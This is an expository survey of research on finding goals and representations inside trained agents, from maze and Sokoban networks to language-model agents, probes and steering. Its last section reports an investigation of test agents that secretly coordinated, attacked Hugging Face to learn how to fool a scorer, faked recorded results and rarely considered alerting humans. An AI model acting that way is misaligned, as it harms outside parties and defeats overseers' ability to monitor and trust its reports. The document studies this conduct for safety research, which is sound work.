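In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal of an agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

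The researchers collected about 5,000 runs in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice could be predicted with 82.4% accuracy from the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent is therefore better described as going for the cheese when it is close enough than as pursuing either goal alone.

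Of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 with high activations at the cheese's location. They replaced these activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice largely through the cheese's location, though they also carry other information.

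A broader test gave weaker results. Across all the open squares in 30 mazes, replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it stayed the same. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero. An average over all squares may hide large effects at a few forks, but the result still suggests that "cheese channels" is an approximate label.

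In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768 by setting one position in one of the channels to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. It sometimes ignored the false location, especially if that location was far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each move along the direct path to a chosen square. They then took the geometric mean:

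$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here *t* is the number of steps, and π(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the correct move at step *i*. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are per-step averages, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a less direct route. Placing real cheese at the chosen square worked better than either intervention, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

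Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. The channels represent the location of something the agent often pursues, and changing that location can redirect the agent. But the change may work by making the network detect cheese in a different place, without affecting how strongly the agent pursues it. Another of their experiments also suggests this. When they subtracted the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in some mazes it behaved just as if they had removed the cheese from the image.

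To explain why the agent prefers nearby cheese to the corner, researchers would need to find where the network compares the two. Mini and colleagues made some progress by finding a change to the activations that drew the agent towards the top right. But reversing the change did not make the agent avoid the corner, so the change is not a simple control for how much the agent favours the corner.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

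*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour and the rules of its environment. The answer is never unique. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that always gets the coin as quickly as possible fits all of these reward functions:

- 10 for the coin
- 20 for the coin
- 10 for reaching the end
- 0 for everything, which makes every policy equally good

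Behaviour can't distinguish the first two reward functions, because doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. This doesn't matter much, since both would also favour the same actions in any new level. The first and third are more of a problem because they favour the same actions in the training levels but not when the coin moves. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to this second kind of ambiguity. Testing an agent in more varied environments can reduce the ambiguity, just as training with a few randomly placed coins helped the agent learn the intended goal.

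To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about the agent's abilities. An agent that runs past a coin may not have learned to seek coins, or it may fail to recognise one that isn't next to a wall. Its behaviour would be the same whether it had the wrong goal or misread the screen. Even a policy that acts at random can be described as pursuing some goal given some set of beliefs, so a description that fits the behaviour may not match anything the agent has learned.

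### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A theorem from 2025 seems to point the other way by showing that behaviour can reveal a great deal about what an agent has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from its policy alone. The proof makes several assumptions:

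- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.
- Goals can be sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

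The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and we want to know how often a push opens it. We ask the agent either to press a left button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or to press a right button and then have it open more than *k* times. If the agent presses the right button for *k* = 6 and the left for *k* = 7, it acts as if it expects about seven openings, so the probability is roughly 0.7.

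Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the agent. For *n* greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5 and an optimal agent that can handle 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as an optimal one, the bound rises to 0.14. An agent that can handle long sequences of subgoals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails. But if the agent is only good at goals that depend on the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

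Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The theorem implies that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. It doesn't imply that the network stores those rules separately or uses them to plan, since a huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of it.

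This result doesn't conflict with the ambiguity of rewards, because the two arguments start from different information.

| What the researcher knows | What the researcher wants to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The environment and the policy | The goal | Many goals may fit |
| The goals and the policy's response to each | The environment's rules | An estimate with limited error |

In the theorem, the researcher chooses the goals and gives them to the agent. The CoinRun agent doesn't take a goal as input, so the researcher can't give it a different one and see how it responds. Its training reward can't replace a known goal either, because we're trying to find out whether the agent pursues that reward.

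The method can also recover an agent's mistaken beliefs. If we assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model* of the environment, the same calculation recovers that model. This would help explain why a competent agent takes a bad action. But the method assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it.

### Whether the Sokoban network has its own values

Taufeeque and colleagues make the most ambitious claim about a goal inside a trained agent. They call their Sokoban network a *mesa-optimiser*, a term from 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning, and argue that the values it uses to choose between routes differ from its training reward.

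The network does something like optimisation when it builds routes and chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in its path channels to action values, because targets raise the activations, obstacles lower them, and the network usually chooses the move with the higher activation.

The training reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing it and −0.1 for every step. If the path channels represented this reward accurately, longer routes should have lower values. But in the test with two partly built routes, the network chose the longer one, so Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that its values don't account for route length.

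There is strong evidence that the network searches for routes, but much weaker evidence that it has different values. The test used a single level, and the researchers wrote the partly built routes into the recurrent state themselves. In ordinary play, the network usually takes the shorter route because it completes that route first.

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds shortest routes in a similar way. It explores outward one step at a time and stops at the first route that reaches the destination, so it never compares the lengths of finished routes. If someone gave a longer route a head start, the algorithm might return it, but we wouldn't conclude that it valued long routes or was indifferent to length. On this weaker reading, the Sokoban network has learned an approximate way to earn its training reward, and the test put it in a state where the approximation fails.

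The step penalty was also small. Six extra steps would add a penalty of 0.6, compared with a reward of 11 for putting the last box on its target, so measuring length precisely would have increased the network's reward only slightly during training. Other parts of the network may still represent length. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the critic estimates the return by counting active squares in the path channels. As in CoinRun, the critic's values may therefore differ from those that guide the agent's actions.

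The claim also differs from goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal optimisation, and their experiments don't show that the CoinRun agent performs any search. The Sokoban network, by contrast, may search and have a goal close to the intended one.

Tests in ordinary levels, without altering the recurrent state, would help decide between the two readings. The network extends straight routes more easily than ones that turn, so researchers could build many levels with a short, winding route and a longer, straighter one. If the agent often took the longer route even with extra time to plan, that would support the claim that its values differ from the reward. If it did so only without the extra time, an unfinished search would be a better explanation.

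Researchers could also train new networks with a larger step penalty. If those networks reliably chose the shorter route in the same levels, the original network probably made its mistakes because its training punished them too little. If the new networks made the same mistakes, the cause would more likely be the structure of the network or the way it learns to search.

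## Language-model agents and their written reasoning

A language-model agent often writes down why it is about to do something, which the Sokoban and CoinRun networks cannot do. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make it an agent, developers give it a written task and connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, a program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text before writing its next action. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to generate the tokens from successful runs, such as runs in which its code passes the tests.

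The agent's memory is therefore partly readable. An experimenter can delete a sentence from the text, which is much easier than finding a cue in a recurrent state. But the model also computes activations for every token and uses them when it writes later tokens, and these activations can carry information that the words don't.

A language-model agent's actions are long strings, not choices from a fixed list. If the model gives each token in a 20-token command a probability of 0.95, the exact command has a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, although most of the alternatives may do the same thing in slightly different words. To ask why the agent did one thing rather than another, researchers have to group strings by their effects or limit the agent to a short list of options.

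### Reasoning that does the work and reasoning that reports it

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy the cheapest of three cables, including delivery. It writes that the first costs 9 in total, the second 12 and the third 14, and then clicks on the first. An experimenter changes the 9 to 15 and lets the agent continue. If it now clicks on the second cable, the written total affected its choice. If it still clicks on the first, it may have made its choice inside the network and written the totals only as a report. It may also have noticed the error and recalculated the total, so a single edit can miss a real dependence on the written reasoning, just as a one-step intervention on memory can miss a dependence on memory.

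Written reasoning can be part of the computation that produces an agent's choice and still omit a cause of that choice. Suppose the shop labels the first cable "recommended", and the label makes the agent omit the delivery charge from that cable's total. The agent acts on the totals it wrote, so editing them changes its choice, but the label never appears in its reasoning. The experimenter has to remove the label and run the agent again to discover the label's influence.

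Much of the evidence on written reasoning concerns whether it affects the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. One experiment it cites found that the sentences with the most influence on the final answer were those that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty. Another found that when models went back to check their work, they mostly confirmed the answer they already had. The same piece of reasoning can therefore contain both text that helps produce the answer and text that only comments on it.

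Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments also suggest that written plans matter. In the logic problems where experimenters inserted wrong steps, the answer rarely depended on a single uncorrected passage, but the model may still have needed written reasoning.

Some causes of what a model writes may be detectable only in its activations. Hu and colleagues report that linear probes can detect whether a model's answer is correct, and that this information is closely related to whether the model reconsiders. A model that writes "let me check that" may be responding to a sign of error that does not appear in its text.

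Reinforcement learning that rewards only the result encourages a model to write whatever helps it achieve that result. It does not directly reward the model for mentioning every influence on its choice, and penalising certain statements could teach the model to leave them out. Written reasoning may also be more informative in some models than in others. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

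### What reinforcement learning changes in a model

One way to study the effect of reinforcement learning is to compare a model's activations before and after training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model they trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They tested it on single answers, not on runs with tools.

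They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Separate autoencoders for each stage of training would produce dictionaries that don't match, so the researchers trained one on activations from the original model and all the later versions. They could then measure how much each feature *f* had changed:

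$$\Delta_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

where *ā<sub>f</sub>*(0) is the feature's average activation in the original model and *ā<sub>f</sub>*(*T*) its average after training.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were larger in later layers. The features that strengthened were mostly active on arithmetic symbols, the edges of equations and the start of new steps. Those that weakened were active on the problem's objects and units, or on connecting words.

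The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without any reinforcement learning.

| | Original model | Original model with features added | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the improvement, but most of it was in format. When the researchers checked only whether the answer was correct, accuracy changed much less. The original model could already solve many of the problems but didn't present its answers in a way the automatic grader could read.

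Training the model for 2,000 more steps raised its maths accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. But about 86% of the increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps of training, before most of the gain in reasoning. A model can therefore start to write more orderly reasoning well before it gets much better at the problems, and the tidier text is not evidence that its reasoning has become more faithful.

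Du and colleagues also examined 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original version solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per try. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made existing solutions more likely. Whether it can also produce new solutions is still disputed. Hu and colleagues cite work in which trained models found solutions that the original models didn't. They also cite later studies suggesting that this happens when earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

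If the conclusion also holds for agents, the reward may explain why a behaviour became common, but the behaviour itself came from the text the model learned from earlier. However, an agent with tools also learns from the results of its own actions, so reinforcement learning may change an agent more than it changed these maths models.

### Better actions that the agent doesn't take

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether an agent that chooses a bad action has failed to recognise the better one. They used three released models, did no reinforcement learning of their own, and did not train the agents on the study's tasks. Developers routinely use reinforcement learning in the last stage of training such models.

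In the first task, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, although earlier observations remain in the text it reads. The researchers valued each move by the length of the shortest path to the goal after that move, treating unseen squares as free. They trained a linear probe on 1,200 maps to read these values from the model's activations just before the model wrote its move.

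The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the reward depends on how well the purchase matches the instructions. The researchers couldn't list every search the agent might type, so they studied only clicks on products. They estimated the value of each click by letting the agent continue from it 40 times and averaging the rewards, then trained a probe to predict which of two product clicks had the higher value.

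The table shows how often only the probe or only the agent preferred the better action at a single decision. In the remaining cases, both were right or both were wrong.

| Model | Grid: only probe right | Grid: only agent right | WebShop: only probe right | WebShop: only agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
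| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the values of actions but don't reliably use them. This resembles the chess network that ranked winning moves first in a middle layer and then ranked others above them. But comparing the probe with the agent favours the probe, because the researchers trained the probe on the correct answers and didn't train the agent. The agent may represent only the obstacles and the direction of the goal, and the probe may have learned to combine them into action values. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers need to consider carefully what the presence of information in a network can prove.

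The Grid probe did well even when the agent had to go around a known obstacle, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. A linear probe on the partial map itself would be a stricter comparison, because on such a small map the neighbouring squares and the direction of the goal may be nearly enough to choose the best move.

The researchers next tried to make the agents use the values. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe reads had little effect. This can happen if a higher value normally raises two activations, the probe reads the first and the rest of the network reads the second. They therefore measured how the activations normally change when the value changes, by fitting a matrix *B* to many pairs of cases:

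$$B=\arg\min_{B}\sum_i w_i\,\|\Delta\mathbf h_i-B\,\Delta\mathbf v_i\|^2+\lambda\|B\|^2$$

Here Δ**v**<sub>i</sub> is the difference in value between the two cases in pair *i*, and Δ**h**<sub>i</sub> is the difference in activations. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* sets how much each pair counts, and λ keeps the entries of *B* small. To make an action more attractive, the researchers multiply the desired change in value by *B* and add the result to the activations. Doing this in late layers shifted the agents' preferences more consistently than random changes of the same size.

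They also tested this method over whole runs, using the probe to choose which action to favour at each step. In Grid, the smallest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30% on 100 new maps, and the other two models' rates rose from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, with the largest gain from 0.358 to 0.452.

These gains show that changing the activations can improve behaviour, but not that the agents had already worked out the right action, because a probe that had itself learned to work out good moves would also help. In Grid, the researchers also replaced proposed moves into known obstacles or off the map with the probe's best valid move, which may account for some of the gain. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks would reward a model for using whatever it represents about an action's value, so the gap between probe and agent might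 be smaller in an agent trained that way.

### Clicking on things that aren't there

Web agents sometimes try to use a button or search box that isn't on the page. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. They did not train the model by reinforcement learning, and they tested its internals on single steps taken from longer runs.

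At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page. In 300 runs, it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. When asked to find a used car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Many of the elements it invented, such as "Search" or "Find", fitted what it was trying to do.

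A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the agent wrote anything. Given one step with an invented element and one with a real element, the probe scored the invented one higher about 80% of the time. The mistake was much easier to predict by the time the agent started to write the element's name. This suggests that the agent is often committed to the mistake early. If so, any reason it wrote afterwards could not have caused the mistake. But a page without a search box may itself make the mistake likely, and the probe may partly be detecting such pages.

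The researchers then pushed the activations along a probe's direction just before the agent named an element. This corrected 85% of the mistakes but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, the share of invented elements would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. The corrected actions were on the list but may still have been useless for the task.

The intervention also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a standard data format, to numbered lines. The probe's direction evidently reflected the list's format as well as the mistake.

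Finding which parts of the network caused the mistakes was much harder. The best combination of changes to its components corrected only 8.9% of them. Scrambling the list of actions often made no difference. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, so it could copy the name from its readable record of past actions. A recurrent state can also hold a second copy of the same information.

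Aghzal and colleagues also tried to create matched runs for activation patching by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an element in only 38% of these cases, and after one step the two runs were on different pages with different histories. Experimenters can rarely change a cue on a live website while keeping everything else the same, as they can in a corridor.

### Explaining a long run from its records

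In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran for days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, is based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

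The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified software flaw to obtain a secret code. In many of the tasks, the flaw couldn't produce the code. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and soon worked out the codes by another method. They could have submitted these and passed, because OpenAI didn't check transcripts for how the codes were obtained. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way.

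The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. This explanation depends on the agents' false belief, because without it they would have had no need to fool the scorer.

To find out why agents joined, the investigators had AI analysts label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

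| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

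These figures describe the agents that joined but don't explain why they joined when others stayed out. If the agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain the difference. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the time quickly joined, so there were few agents that stayed out to compare them with.

The agents' stated doubts rarely stopped them. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. An agent's correct written judgement can therefore have little effect on its action, as can a correct value in its activations.

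Sometimes a written objection changed what happened. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent then wrote that it would not send the email. Because the agent changed course right after the objection, this is better evidence that the objection influenced it than a stated reason alone, although nobody ran the same agent without the objection.

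Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Several of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway for having seen the code, so they had little to lose, and their risk-taking is only weak evidence that they valued the group's success above their own. Another agent abandoned a risky part of an experiment because that part might spoil the agent's own result. The agents' behaviour fits a mixture of goals better than pure loyalty to the group.

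### How far to trust the records

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to fake the recorded results of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

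Wijk and colleagues note that the agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could also have read it. This is modest evidence that the agents weren't writing their reasoning to mislead the scorer. However, one agent wondered whether its thoughts were recorded, and even honest reasoning can omit a cause of the agent's decision.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to point out that an agent had given malicious code an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. Outside readers have even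 less evidence, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an internal research model. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the model's behaviour, and OpenAI withheld some details of the training from the published report. One researcher noted that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some cases. That could explain why they accepted assignments, even if they gave other motives in their reasoning.

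OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident, so the investigators could not change what one of these agents had read and run it again. With access to the model, they could restart many agents from just before each one joined and tell them, correctly, that the scorer checks only the code. If most then submitted their codes and stayed out, the false belief about the scorer would be a strong explanation for why agents joined. If most still joined, the more likely cause would be the messages from other agents or a general tendency to follow the group. The correction would have to stay in place throughout the run, because other agents would keep repeating the mistake in their messages.
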